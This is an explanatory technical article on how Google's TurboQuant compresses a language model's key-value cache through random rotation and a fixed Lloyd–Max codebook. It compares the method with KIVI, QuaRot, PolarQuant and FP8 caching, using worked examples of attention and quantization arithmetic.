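# How Google's TurboQuant compresses the key-value cache

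## What the key-value cache is and why it slows a model down

TurboQuant compresses the key-value cache, the vectors that a large language model holds in memory while it generates text. It stores each number in those vectors in roughly 2.5 to 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Amir Zandieh and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research, Majid Daliri of New York University and Majid Hadian of Google DeepMind first described the method in *TurboQuant* in April 2025. The paper later became a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

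On 24 March 2026, almost a year after the paper appeared, Google publicised the method in *TurboQuant*, a post on Google Research's blog (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026). The post claims that TurboQuant can cut the vectors to 3 bits per number with no retraining and no loss of accuracy, and that it reduces the memory they occupy by a factor of at least 6. It also claims that on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) made by NVIDIA, the 4-bit version computes attention scores up to 8 times faster than a model can with uncompressed 32-bit keys. The paper was more cautious about accuracy and reported no loss at 3.5 bits and a marginal loss at 2.5. TechInformed's *Google publishes TurboQuant to ease AI memory strain* pointed out this difference.

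All three claims concern the key-value cache, which exists because of the way language models compute attention.

### Attention, prefill and decode

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Attention is the mechanism that connects them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form of attention described here, along with the transformer, the design most language models are based on.

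For each token, the model multiplies its internal representation of that token by three learned matrices and obtains three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far. The comparison is an inner product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The larger the inner product, the more the earlier token contributes to the result. The model divides each inner product by the square root of *d*, the number of coordinates, because inner products tend to grow with the length of the vectors' coordinate lists and would otherwise become extreme. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The output of attention is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

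$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

For example, let *d* = 4, and let three tokens have the keys (1, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). If the query is (2, 0, 1, 1), its inner products with the keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on the three tokens' values in the output.

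A real model repeats this computation across a stack of layers. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own smaller queries, keys and values.

A language model generates text in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass and computes the keys and values of all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it produces the answer token by token, and at each step it computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token only. Lockwood (2026) explains in *What are KV caches really?* that keys and values are worth storing because they never change once computed and every later token needs them. The model stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. It doesn't store queries, because it uses each one only in its own step.

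Without the cache, the model would have to repeat the prefill for every token of the answer. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that a prefill of 128,000 tokens with Meta's Llama-3-70B takes 56.9 seconds at 70 percent of an H100's peak arithmetic rate. Waiting that long for each token would make the model too slow to use, so in practice every deployed model keeps a cache.

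### How large the cache gets, and how long it takes to read

The size of the cache follows from a product:

**cache bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens**

Zandieh and colleagues tested TurboQuant on two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and each head has 128 coordinates. In BF16, a 16-bit format that GPUs compute with directly, each number takes 2 bytes. The cache therefore needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes for every token, where the first 2 counts keys and values. At 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the cache takes up 13.1 gigabytes (GB). The model's weights, the learned numbers that stay the same for every request, take up about 16 GB.

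Meta's engineers had already made this cache smaller by using grouped-query attention. Each layer of the model has 32 query heads, and each group of four shares one key-value head. If every query head had its own key-value head, the same 100,000 tokens would need 52 GB.

During decode, the GPU has to read the whole cache for every token it generates, because attention compares the new query with every stored key and computes the output from every stored value. NVIDIA lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading the 13.1 GB cache takes 3.9 milliseconds. Reading the weights, which the GPU must also do once per step, takes another 4.8 milliseconds. Each step therefore takes at least 8.7 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 115 tokens per second for this request, however fast the GPU does arithmetic.

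| Tokens in context | Cache size | Time to read it | Cache as share of bytes read per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 GB | 0.04 ms | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.3 GB | 0.4 ms | 8% |
| 100,000 | 13.1 GB | 3.9 ms | 45% |
| 488,000 | 64 GB | 19 ms | 80% |

*Llama-3.1-8B in BF16 on one H100, one request at a time, counting only weights and cache.*

Arithmetic has little effect on these times. For each 2-byte number stored in the cache, the GPU does one multiplication and one addition for each of the four query heads that share it, which is 8 operations, or 4 per byte. Singh puts the balance point of an H100 at 295 operations per byte, below which the arithmetic units wait for data. Attention during decode is far below that point. During prefill, by contrast, the GPU uses each weight it reads for thousands of prompt tokens at once, so the speed of arithmetic is the limit.

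For short conversations, then, reading the cache adds little to the model's work. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) profiles Qwen3-8B, an open model of similar size, and reports that the cache accounts for 0.5 percent of all reads at 512 tokens and 24.2 percent at 32,000. The cache becomes a burden sooner when a GPU serves many people at once. The GPU can process a batch of requests together and read the weights once for all of them, but it has to read a separate cache for each request. Singh calculates that cache reads overtake weight reads at 122,500 tokens for a single request to the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and at only 3,800 tokens each for a batch of 32 requests.

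The growing cache also uses up memory. After the weights are loaded, an H100 has about 64 GB left, enough to cache 488,000 tokens, so it can hold at most four requests of 100,000 tokens at once. The shortage is worse for larger models. *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 405B runs on a server with eight GPUs, with its weights mostly in 8-bit form, 106 GiB remain for the cache (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a GB). Serving 128 simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each would need 2,016 GiB. Balın (2026), in *SealKV*, calls the cache the dominant cost of serving models for long contexts and for agents, which are programs in which a model works through many steps by itself.

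Compressing the cache therefore makes room for more requests and leaves fewer bytes to read, but the speedup is limited. Even if the cache in the 100,000-token example shrank to nothing, the step would still take the 4.8 milliseconds needed for the weights, so a single request could run at most 1.8 times faster. Singh derives the general rule that the speedup approaches the compression factor only when cache reads far outweigh weight reads. Google's eightfold speedup applies to an even smaller part of the work, computing the attention scores, which uses the keys but not the values.

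### Quantization

Quantization replaces a number with the nearest entry on a short list of allowed values. The list is called a codebook, and its entries are called centroids. The computer stores only the index of the chosen entry. An index of *b* bits can distinguish 2<sup>*b*</sup> entries, so a 2-bit index allows a codebook of four entries.

Suppose a codebook has the centroids −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with indices 0 to 3. For the vector (0.3, −1.2, 0.9, −0.1), the nearest centroids are 0.5, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the stored indices are 2, 0, 2 and 1. These take 8 bits instead of 64. Looking up the indices gives the reconstruction (0.5, −1.5, 0.5, −0.5). The original values can't be recovered from the indices, since 0.3 and 0.9 are both stored as 2.

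A method's bit-width is the average number of bits it stores per coordinate, which can be a fraction. Zandieh and colleagues report 2.5 bits for a setup that gives 3 bits to 32 of a vector's 128 coordinates and 2 bits to the other 96.

The example used scalar quantization, which treats every coordinate separately. Vector quantization assigns one index to several coordinates. A codebook for groups of four coordinates might have 256 entries, each a list of four numbers. An index then takes 8 bits, which is again 2 bits per coordinate. Rounding four coordinates separately to four levels also produces 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible results, but they lie on a regular grid. A vector codebook can put its 256 points where the data are dense, and so make smaller errors with the same storage.

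Vector quantization requires finding good points, usually by running a clustering algorithm on sample data, and then searching through the codebook's entries to encode each group. The codebook also grows exponentially with the size of the group. Quantizing a whole 128-coordinate key this way at 2 bits per coordinate would require a codebook of 2<sup>256</sup> entries, which no computer could hold. Zandieh and colleagues call TurboQuant a vector quantizer because its error guarantees apply to whole vectors, although it rounds each coordinate separately after rotating the vector.

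There are two ways to measure the damage, and TurboQuant comes in a version for each. Write *x* for the original vector and *x̂* for its reconstruction. The mean-squared error (MSE) is the expected squared distance between them:

$$D_{\text{mse}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2\right]$$

The expectation is over the method's own random choices, and the vector may be any vector, including the least favourable. Despite its name, the MSE adds up the squared errors of the coordinates instead of averaging them. In the example, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.16, which add up to 0.45. Zandieh and colleagues state their results for vectors of length 1, so the MSE is also the squared error as a fraction of the vector's squared length. In the example, that fraction is 0.45 / 2.35, or 0.19.

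Attention uses keys only through their inner products with queries, so for keys a second measure is closer to the purpose. The inner-product error is the expected squared difference between the true and the reconstructed inner product with some other vector *y*:

$$D_{\text{prod}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\langle y, x\rangle - \langle y, \hat{x}\rangle\right|^2\right]$$

The same reconstruction, with the same MSE, can give a large inner-product error for one *y* and a small error for another. With *y* = (1, 1, 1, 1), the true inner product in the example is −0.1 and the reconstruction gives −1.0, an error of 0.9. With *y* = (1, 1, 1, −1), the true value is 0.1 and the reconstruction gives 0, an error of 0.1. Both *y* have the same length, but the coordinate errors mostly add up in the first case and mostly cancel in the second. *Dual-QK* (2026) documents a related effect in real caches, where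 a coordinate with a modest reconstruction error can contribute a large error to the scores if queries tend to be large in that coordinate.

Zandieh and colleagues also want the estimated inner product to be unbiased, meaning that its average over the method's random choices equals the true value. Individual estimates can still be too high or too low, as long as these errors cancel out on average. If the estimates were a tenth too small on average, repeating the method with new random choices would not remove that error.

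### Errors in keys and errors in values

Keys and values play different parts in attention, and errors in them do different harm. If hats mark the quantities that a model computes from a quantized cache, the error in the output splits exactly into two sums:

$$\hat{o} - o = \sum_i (\hat{a}_i - a_i)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_i \hat{a}_i\,(\hat{v}_i - v_i)$$

The first sum comes from the keys, and the only errors in it are changes in the weights. The second comes from the values, where each error is scaled by the weight of its token. *Output-Aware Rotation for INT2 KV-Cache Quantization* (2026) uses this kind of exact split to choose a rotation by its effect on the attention output.

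The three-token example above shows how errors in keys and values have different effects. Suppose the second key was (1, 0, 0, 0) but is read back from the cache as (2, 0, 0, 0). Its inner product with the query rises from 2 to 4, and its score rises from 1 to 2. The weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first token loses almost a third of its weight, even though its own key is unchanged, and now counts no more than the second. If the keys were correct and the second token's value had an error of the same size, the weights would not change, and the output would shift by 0.24 times that error.

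Softmax amplifies errors in the keys because it is exponential. An error of δ in a token's score multiplies that token's weight, relative to the others, by *e*<sup>δ</sup>. Errors in the values pass through a weighted average, which tends to dampen them. If attention spreads evenly over 100 tokens and their errors are independent, most of the error cancels out, but if nearly all the weight falls on one token, that token's error passes almost fully into the output.

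Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed *D-Quant*, a compression method from the Chinese company Tencent, and found in their experiments that keys were more sensitive to compression than values. With an average of 2.26 bits per number, they gave keys 2.68 bits and values 1.84. *Quantize What Counts* (2025) gives another reason to favour keys. In Llama 3.3 70B, key matrices consistently have larger singular values than value matrices, which roughly means that the keys contain larger numbers. At the same precision, larger numbers produce larger absolute errors.

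### Why the cache needs quantizing as it grows

Engineers had been quantizing model weights for years before TurboQuant, using many techniques that need time to process the weights in advance. This is practical because weights are fixed once training ends. A developer can run sample text through the model, work out which weights most affect its output, adjust the rounding accordingly and publish the result. The work may take hours, but it only has to be done once for all later users.

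The key-value cache can't be compressed in advance, because its contents don't exist until someone sends a prompt, and they differ from one prompt to the next. For every token, Llama-3.1-8B produces 512 new vectors of 128 coordinates, one key and one value for each of the 8 heads in each of 32 layers. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore produces about 51 million vectors during prefill. Each decode step then adds another 512 and lasts only a few milliseconds, so any time spent compressing vectors reduces the time saved by reading a smaller cache.

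Learned codebooks fit badly into this schedule. Product quantization, a standard technique, learns a codebook for groups of coordinates by clustering. When Zandieh and colleagues timed it in their experiments on searching vector databases, it took 37 seconds at 4 bits on a sample of 100,000 vectors with 200 coordinates each.

One compromise is for a developer to choose the settings in advance, using caches produced by sample prompts, and hope that real prompts resemble the samples. Another is to let some tokens accumulate at full precision before compressing them. Balın's SealKV compresses each block of the cache only after all its tokens have arrived, and can then remove an offset that neighbouring tokens share.

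TurboQuant goes further by fixing its codebook before the first prompt arrives. It needs no sample text and no statistics about the vectors it will store, so it can compress and store a key as soon as the model has computed it. Zandieh and colleagues call this approach data-oblivious.

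## How earlier methods quantized the cache

Since early 2024, several groups have published methods that quantize the key-value cache with no retraining and little or no preparation, and TurboQuant reuses ideas from some of them. Most of these methods address the problem that a few of the numbers in a key are much larger than the rest.

### Outliers and scaling constants

The simplest quantizer, round-to-nearest, takes a group of numbers and spaces its allowed values evenly between the smallest and the largest. At *b* bits, the step between neighbouring values is

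$$s = \frac{\max - \min}{2^b - 1}$$

To read a number back, the computer multiplies the stored index by *s* and adds the minimum, so it must also store two extra numbers for each group, a scale (*s*) and an offset (the minimum).

At 2 bits, the group −1.2, −0.5, 0.3 and 1.2 has a step of 0.8 and allowed values of −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, so no error exceeds 0.1. Adding a fifth number, 10.8, increases the step to 4 and changes the allowed values to −1.2, 2.8, 6.8 and 10.8. The first three numbers now round to −1.2 and the fourth rounds to 2.8, while 6.8 goes unused. The sum of the squared errors for the original four numbers rises from 0.02 to 5.3.

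In *KIVI*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) plotted the caches of two open models, Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B, and found that the same few coordinates of the keys were very large across tokens. These are called outlier channels, where a channel is one coordinate followed across all tokens. The values showed no such pattern.

The usual remedy is to use small groups, so that an outlier reduces precision only for the numbers in its own group. But every group needs its own scale and offset, which take 32 bits together if each is stored at 16 bits. A group of *G* numbers stored at *b* bits each therefore takes *b* + 32/*G* bits per number. With groups of 32, the overhead is 1 bit per number, so "2-bit" storage takes 3 bits and the compression factor falls from 8 to 5.3. Groups of 16 add 2 bits per number, and groups of 128 add a quarter of a bit. According to *QJL* (2024), which introduced the one-bit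 method that TurboQuant later incorporated, the overhead can be 1 or 2 bits per number, depending on group size.

This arithmetic explains why TurboQuant's table of results lists KIVI's 2-bit and 4-bit versions at 3 and 5 bits. KIVI's main experiments used groups of 32, which add one bit per number.

The entry for TurboQuant itself is harder to reproduce. The paper's formula gives an average of 2.5 bits for 32 coordinates at 3 bits and 96 at 2, but the correct average is 2.25. TurboQuant also has to store the length of each vector it compresses, and it treats the two sets of coordinates as separate vectors. Two 16-bit lengths would add the missing quarter of a bit per coordinate, but the formula has no term for them.

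### KIVI

KIVI's main idea is to group key coordinates by channel, so that the same coordinate from 32 consecutive tokens shares one scale and one offset. Grouping by token would put 32 neighbouring coordinates of one key together, and an outlier channel would then spoil one group in every token. With grouping by channel, an outlier channel doesn't affect the others, which keep their own narrow ranges. The outlier channel can also be quantized well. If its values in four consecutive tokens are 10.2, 10.5, 10.8 and 11.1, the step at 2 bits is 0.3 and the quantizer reproduces all four.

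Liu and colleagues compared grouping by token with grouping by channel on Llama-2-13B. For keys, the relative error in the attention weights was 47.0 by token and 9.6 by channel. For values, grouping by token worked better, with an error in the attention output of 3.6, compared with 49.9 by channel. The relative errors in the reconstructed values themselves were similar, at 4.6 by token and 3.7 by channel.

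Values are grouped by token because most of the attention weight usually falls on a few tokens, whose values need to be accurate. If 32 tokens share constants, an extreme value in an unimportant token can stretch the range and make an important token's values less accurate. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the model scored 66.4 without compression and 63.5 with keys grouped by channel and values by token, both at 2 bits. Grouping both by token gave 52.9, and any arrangement with values grouped by channel scored below 3. KVQuant, a method that relies on calibration, was developed independently and also groups keys by channel.

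Grouping keys by channel is awkward during decoding because a group is incomplete until 32 tokens have arrived. KIVI therefore keeps the newest keys in a buffer at full precision. When the buffer reaches 128 tokens, KIVI quantizes them all and empties it, so the buffer holds about 64 tokens on average. KIVI could quantize values immediately, but it keeps the latest 128 at full precision too, and quantizes the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

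The buffer also helps preserve accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-13B answered 22.7 percent correctly without compression, 20.8 percent with 2-bit KIVI, and 12.2 percent with the same quantization applied to every token, including the newest. The buffer takes little extra memory in a long context. Keeping 128 tokens at 16 bits adds less than 0.02 bits per number at 100,000 tokens, but at 1,000 tokens it can raise the average from 3 bits to 4.7.

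KIVI leaves generated tokens unquantized only while they are in the buffer, so its algorithm would compress most of a 1,000-token answer. Zandieh and colleagues, however, write that KIVI leaves generated tokens unquantized, and present TurboQuant's compression of them as a difference between the methods.

KIVI can also reduce its 1-bit overhead by using larger groups. When Liu and colleagues doubled the group size to 64, the 2-bit version needed only 2.5 bits per number, and its GSM8K score was 21.0, no worse than before. At a group size of 128, the score fell to 17.3.

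### QuaRot

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) instead removes the outliers before quantizing. It compresses a model's weights, intermediate results and cache to 4 bits. For the cache, it relies on the fact that multiplying a query and a key by the same rotation matrix doesn't change their inner product, so the attention weights stay the same.

QuaRot rotates with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. For four coordinates it is

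$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns the key (1, −1, 0, 10) into (5, −4, −5, 6). The vector's length is unchanged, but the outlier is gone because each new coordinate includes plus or minus half of it. The query (2, 0, 1, 1) becomes (2, 1, 0, 1), and its inner product with the key stays 12. Spreading out an outlier works better in longer vectors. In a key of 128 coordinates, an outlier of 10 changes each rotated coordinate by only 10/√128, or about 0.9.

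A Hadamard rotation also takes little computation. Its regular structure lets a GPU rotate 128 coordinates with 896 additions and subtractions, whereas a general matrix would need 16,384 multiplications. For values, a developer can build the rotation within each head into the model's weights in advance, so it adds no computation during generation. This doesn't work for keys, because the model adjusts each key and query for its token's position after applying the weights. QuaRot therefore rotates keys and queries as the model computes them.

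QuaRot then applies ordinary round-to-nearest quantization. With no outliers to isolate, all 128 coordinates of a head can share one scale and one offset. These take 16 bits each, which adds a quarter of a bit per coordinate and brings 4-bit storage to 4.25 bits. Each group lies within a single token, so QuaRot quantizes a new key or value immediately, without a buffer.

Ashkboos and colleagues varied the bit-width of the cache, left the rest of the model uncompressed, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 5.47 without compression, 5.51 with a 4-bit cache and 5.68 with a 3-bit cache, but 9.23 with a 2-bit cache. Reducing the precision of keys raised perplexity more than reducing that of values. It was 5.75 with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, and 8.06 with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values. Rotation made simple rounding work well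 down to about 3 bits, at least by this measure.

The choice of rotation also mattered. With the whole model quantized to 4 bits, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.10 with Hadamard rotations and 7.45 with rotations drawn at random. The random rotations replaced only those that QuaRot builds into the weights, so the result doesn't directly show how they would perform on a cache.

### PolarQuant

QuaRot still measures the range of every vector and stores it. *PolarQuant* (Han, Kacham and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this. It also begins with a rotation, but one drawn at random. After a random rotation, the distribution of the resulting numbers is known in advance, whatever the original key looked like, so the quantizer can use allowed values chosen beforehand. Amir Zandieh and Vahab Mirrokni, who both worked on PolarQuant, published TurboQuant two months later.

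PolarQuant applies this idea to angles. It treats each pair of coordinates as a point on a plane and converts it to a radius, the point's distance from the origin, and an angle, its direction from the origin. It then pairs up the radii and converts those in the same way, and so on.

For example, take the vector (3, 4, 5, 12). The pair (3, 4) has a radius of 5 and an angle of 53.1 degrees, and the pair (5, 12) has a radius of 13 and an angle of 67.4 degrees. The two radii form a new pair, (5, 13), with a radius of 13.9 and an angle of 69.0 degrees. The four coordinates have become one radius and three angles. To reverse the process, multiply 13.9 by the cosine and sine of 69.0 degrees, which gives back 5 and 13. Doing the same with each of those radii and its angle gives back the original four coordinates.

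After a random rotation, the angles from the first round are spread evenly around the full circle. In later rounds each angle compares the lengths of two parts of the vector. Those lengths are positive, so the angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and they tend to be similar, so it is usually close to 45. Han and colleagues derive the distribution exactly. In round ℓ, from the second onward, the probability density of an angle ψ is proportional to

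$$\sin^{\,2^{\ell-1}-1}(2\psi)$$

The peak narrows as the exponent rises, from 1 in the second round to 3 in the third and 7 in the fourth. The standard deviation is about 20 degrees in the second round and 10 in the fourth. A few allowed values are enough to cover such a narrow range.

The practical version stops after four rounds, which turn 16 coordinates into one radius and 15 angles. The eight angles from the first round get 4 bits each, the other seven get 2 bits each, and the radius gets 16 bits. The total is 62 bits for 16 coordinates, or 3.875 bits per coordinate, which TurboQuant rounds to 3.9 in its table.

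The radius alone thus takes up 1 bit per number. PolarQuant doesn't need to find and store a minimum and a maximum, and the radius isn't pure overhead because it replaces one of the 16 coordinates. Zandieh and Mirrokni write in Google's blog post that PolarQuant eliminates the memory overhead of traditional methods, but the version that Han and colleagues tested uses as much memory for full-precision numbers as KIVI does for its scale and offset. Continuing the conversion until a 128-coordinate vector had a single radius would cut that to an eighth of a bit per number.

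Although the distribution is known, Han and colleagues chose the allowed angles by clustering samples. They either prepared one codebook in advance for all prompts and layers or made new ones for each prompt and layer. New codebooks gave slightly better scores but took longer to produce. With a prompt of 16,384 tokens, prefill took 2.9 seconds without compression, 3.4 with the prepared codebook and 11.6 with new ones. In their main accuracy tests, they kept all generated tokens at 16 bits for PolarQuant and every method they compared it with, including KIVI. Zandieh and colleagues' remark about unquantized tokens fits those tests.

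*PolarQuant* (2025) describes an unrelated method of the same name from the same month. This method quantizes only the keys. It converts pairs of coordinates to polar form once, without the other method's later rounds, and replaces the multiplications between queries and keys with table lookups.

### Does TurboQuant use PolarQuant?

Google's announcement has caused some confusion between TurboQuant and PolarQuant. In the blog post, Zandieh and Mirrokni call TurboQuant's first stage "the PolarQuant method" and explain PolarQuant through polar coordinates. Help Net Security's *Google’s TurboQuant cuts AI memory use without losing accuracy* (2026) accordingly said that TurboQuant compresses vectors by converting them to a radius and an angle.

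The algorithm in the TurboQuant paper multiplies a vector by a random rotation matrix and replaces each coordinate of the result with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. To reconstruct the vector, it looks up those entries and reverses the rotation. It does not use polar coordinates. The abstract of the ICLR version describes the same approach, with a known distribution and a separate quantizer for each coordinate. The paper lists PolarQuant in its own row of the results, as a competing method.

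PolarQuant and TurboQuant both apply a random rotation and use a distribution known in advance. PolarQuant then quantizes angles, while TurboQuant quantizes the coordinates directly. The blog post's short summary of TurboQuant's first stage agrees with the TurboQuant paper, describing a rotation followed by a standard quantizer for each part of the vector. However, the post's account of polar coordinates describes PolarQuant.

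### FP8 caching

KIVI, QuaRot, PolarQuant and TurboQuant all store indices in a few bits each. A GPU typically has to unpack these indices and convert them into 16-bit numbers before it can do the multiplications that attention requires. Storing small indices reduces the number of bytes the GPU reads, but unpacking and converting them adds work.

Ashkboos and colleagues timed one layer's attention step with 2,048 tokens in the cache on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. For a single request, the step took 0.71 milliseconds with a 16-bit cache and 1.16 with QuaRot's rotated 4-bit cache. With 32 requests at once, there was far more cache to read, and the 4-bit version was faster, taking 1.25 milliseconds compared with 2.10 for the 16-bit cache.

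FP8 caching saves less memory but avoids the conversion. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format that recent data-centre GPUs, including the H100, can multiply directly. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* (Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues) describes its use in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. vLLM stores keys and values in FP8, converts each new query to FP8, and performs both of attention's large multiplications in that format. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16. FP8 can therefore also speed up prefill, where arithmetic is the limit and a smaller cache alone would help little.

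vLLM's version of FP8 uses one bit for the sign, four for an exponent and three for the digits. The exponent makes the spacing between allowed values grow with their size. Allowed values are an eighth apart between 1 and 2, and 1 apart between 8 and 16. In the group of five numbers from the start of this section, 10.8 becomes 11, while 1.2 becomes 1.25 and 0.3 becomes 0.3125. The outlier no longer makes the smaller numbers less precise, so small groups with their own constants are unnecessary. vLLM needs only one scale for a whole array of keys or values. Kübler and colleagues set it to 1 in their accuracy tests, without calibration, though users can calibrate it on sample data or give each head its own scale.

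Computing in FP8 has its own risk because the H100 loses precision in very long sums of FP8 products, and the attention output is a sum with one term for every token in the context. When a model had to find a fact hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, its accuracy was 91 percent with BF16 and 13 percent with FP8. Kübler and colleagues raised the FP8 accuracy to 89 percent by regularly moving partial sums into full 32-bit storage. This fix slows prefill, making it slower than in BF16 for models with 256 coordinates per head.

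Their timings also support the earlier estimate that an H100 takes 3.9 milliseconds to read 100,000 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's cache. In BF16, each decode step took 4.4 milliseconds longer for every 100,000 tokens of context. In FP8 it took 2.4 milliseconds longer, close to the halving expected from a cache half the size. vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* later compared FP8 with TurboQuant and said that FP8 "remains the default choice".

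| Method | Bits per number | Scaling constants | Calibration | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI | 3 or 5 | Scale and offset per 32 numbers | None | Full precision for up to 128 tokens, then quantized |
| QuaRot (4-bit cache) | 4.25 | Scale and offset per 128 numbers | None for the cache | Quantized on arrival |
| PolarQuant | 3.875 | Radius per 16 numbers | Codebook from sample angles or the prompt itself | Left at 16 bits in the main tests |
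| FP8 in vLLM | 8 | One scale per array, or one per head | Optional | Quantized on arrival |
| TurboQuant | 2.5 or 3.5, as reported | Length of each vector | None for the codebook | Quantized on arrival |

*Bits per number include scaling constants at 16 bits each, except for TurboQuant; KIVI's exclude its full-precision buffer.*

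## Random rotation and a fixed codebook

TurboQuant-mse, the simpler of TurboQuant's two versions, is designed to minimize MSE. It rounds the rotated coordinates directly with a fixed codebook, so it doesn't need QuaRot's scales and offsets or PolarQuant's angles. The other version, TurboQuant-prod, runs the same steps with one bit less and uses the saved bit for a correction.

### Storing and reading a vector

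TurboQuant needs a random rotation matrix and a codebook before the first prompt arrives. The rotation matrix Π has *d* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the number of coordinates in a vector. To make it, Zandieh and colleagues fill a matrix with independent, normally distributed random numbers and apply QR decomposition, a standard procedure that turns the columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1. The codebook contains 2<sup>*b*</sup> centroids, where *b* is the chosen bit-width.

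To store a key or value *v*, the computer follows four steps:

1. Compute the length of *v* and store it.
2. Divide *v* by its length, which gives a vector *x* of length 1.
3. Multiply by the rotation matrix, which gives *y* = Π*x*.
4. For each coordinate of *y*, find the nearest centroid and store its *b*-bit index.

To reconstruct the vector, TurboQuant looks up the centroid for each index, multiplies the resulting list by Πᵀ (the transpose of Π, which reverses the rotation), and scales the result by the stored length.

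With 128 coordinates at 2 bits each, the indices take 256 bits. If the vector's length takes 16 bits, as it does in vLLM's version, the total is 272 bits, or 34 bytes, compared with 256 bytes uncompressed. Storing the length adds an eighth of a bit per coordinate.

TurboQuant uses one rotation matrix for all vectors, as Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*. A separate matrix for each key would be impractical because a matrix for 128 coordinates has 16,384 entries. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) lists the shared matrix as a limitation. TurboQuant's guarantees describe the average over random draws of the matrix. Once the matrix is fixed, a given vector gets the same error every time, and keys that point in similar directions get similar errors.

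### Why the rotated coordinates have a known distribution

A vector of length 1 is a point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. A random rotation moves it to a uniformly random point on that surface, whether the original key had one coordinate much larger than the rest or 128 of similar size.

In three dimensions, each coordinate of such a point is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. In higher dimensions, values near 0 become more likely. The probability density of a coordinate at the value *t* is

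$$f(t) = c\,(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

The constant *c* depends only on *d* and makes the total probability equal 1. The formula describes a Beta distribution, stretched to run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

The variance of each coordinate is exactly 1/*d*, because the *d* squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average. When *d* is large, (1 − *t*²)<sup>(*d*−3)/2</sup> is close to *e*<sup>−*dt*²/2</sup>, the bell curve of a normal distribution. *OrbitQuant* (2026), which uses TurboQuant's quantizer to compress image and video generators, reports that the approximation is close for 64 or more coordinates. In a key of 128 coordinates, the standard deviation is 0.088, and fewer than one coordinate in a thousand exceeds 0.3 in absolute value.

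Rounding each coordinate separately also works better if the coordinates don't depend on each other. In two dimensions, one coordinate determines the other except for its sign, but in 128 dimensions the dependence is weak. Suppose one coordinate is 0.2, more than two standard deviations from 0. The other 127 then share the remaining 0.96 of the squared length, and their standard deviation falls only from 0.088 to 0.087. One coordinate gives almost no information about another, so the quantizer loses little by ignoring the dependence.

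This derivation assumes a fully random rotation. Engineers usually use a faster one, so the distribution of real rotated keys has to be measured. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) found a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0005 between the distribution of rotated keys and the ideal one, where 0 means the two are identical. It concludes that a codebook fitted to sample keys would not improve on the fixed one, and might do worse because samples are finite.

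*UltraQuant* (2026), which adapts 4-bit TurboQuant for agents, found a larger discrepancy. Refitting the 16 centroids to keys captured from a model reduced the squared error by 10.3 percent and raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 1.2 percentage points. UltraQuant used one fixed rotation instead of a randomised one, which may explain part of the difference. In its experiments, rotation mattered much more than fitting. Without rotation, even centroids fitted to the model left about 2.3 times the error.

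### How the Lloyd–Max algorithm chooses the centroids

Once the distribution is known, the best codebook can be calculated without any data. To have the smallest expected squared error, a codebook must meet two conditions. First, the boundary between two neighbouring centroids must lie halfway between them, so that every number rounds to the nearest centroid. Second, each centroid must be the average of all the numbers that round to it.

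The Lloyd–Max algorithm satisfies these conditions by alternating between them. It starts with a guess for the centroids, places the boundaries at the midpoints between them, moves each centroid to the average of its interval, and repeats until the centroids stop moving. Product quantization's clustering works similarly but averages over sample vectors, while TurboQuant computes the averages from the density formula.

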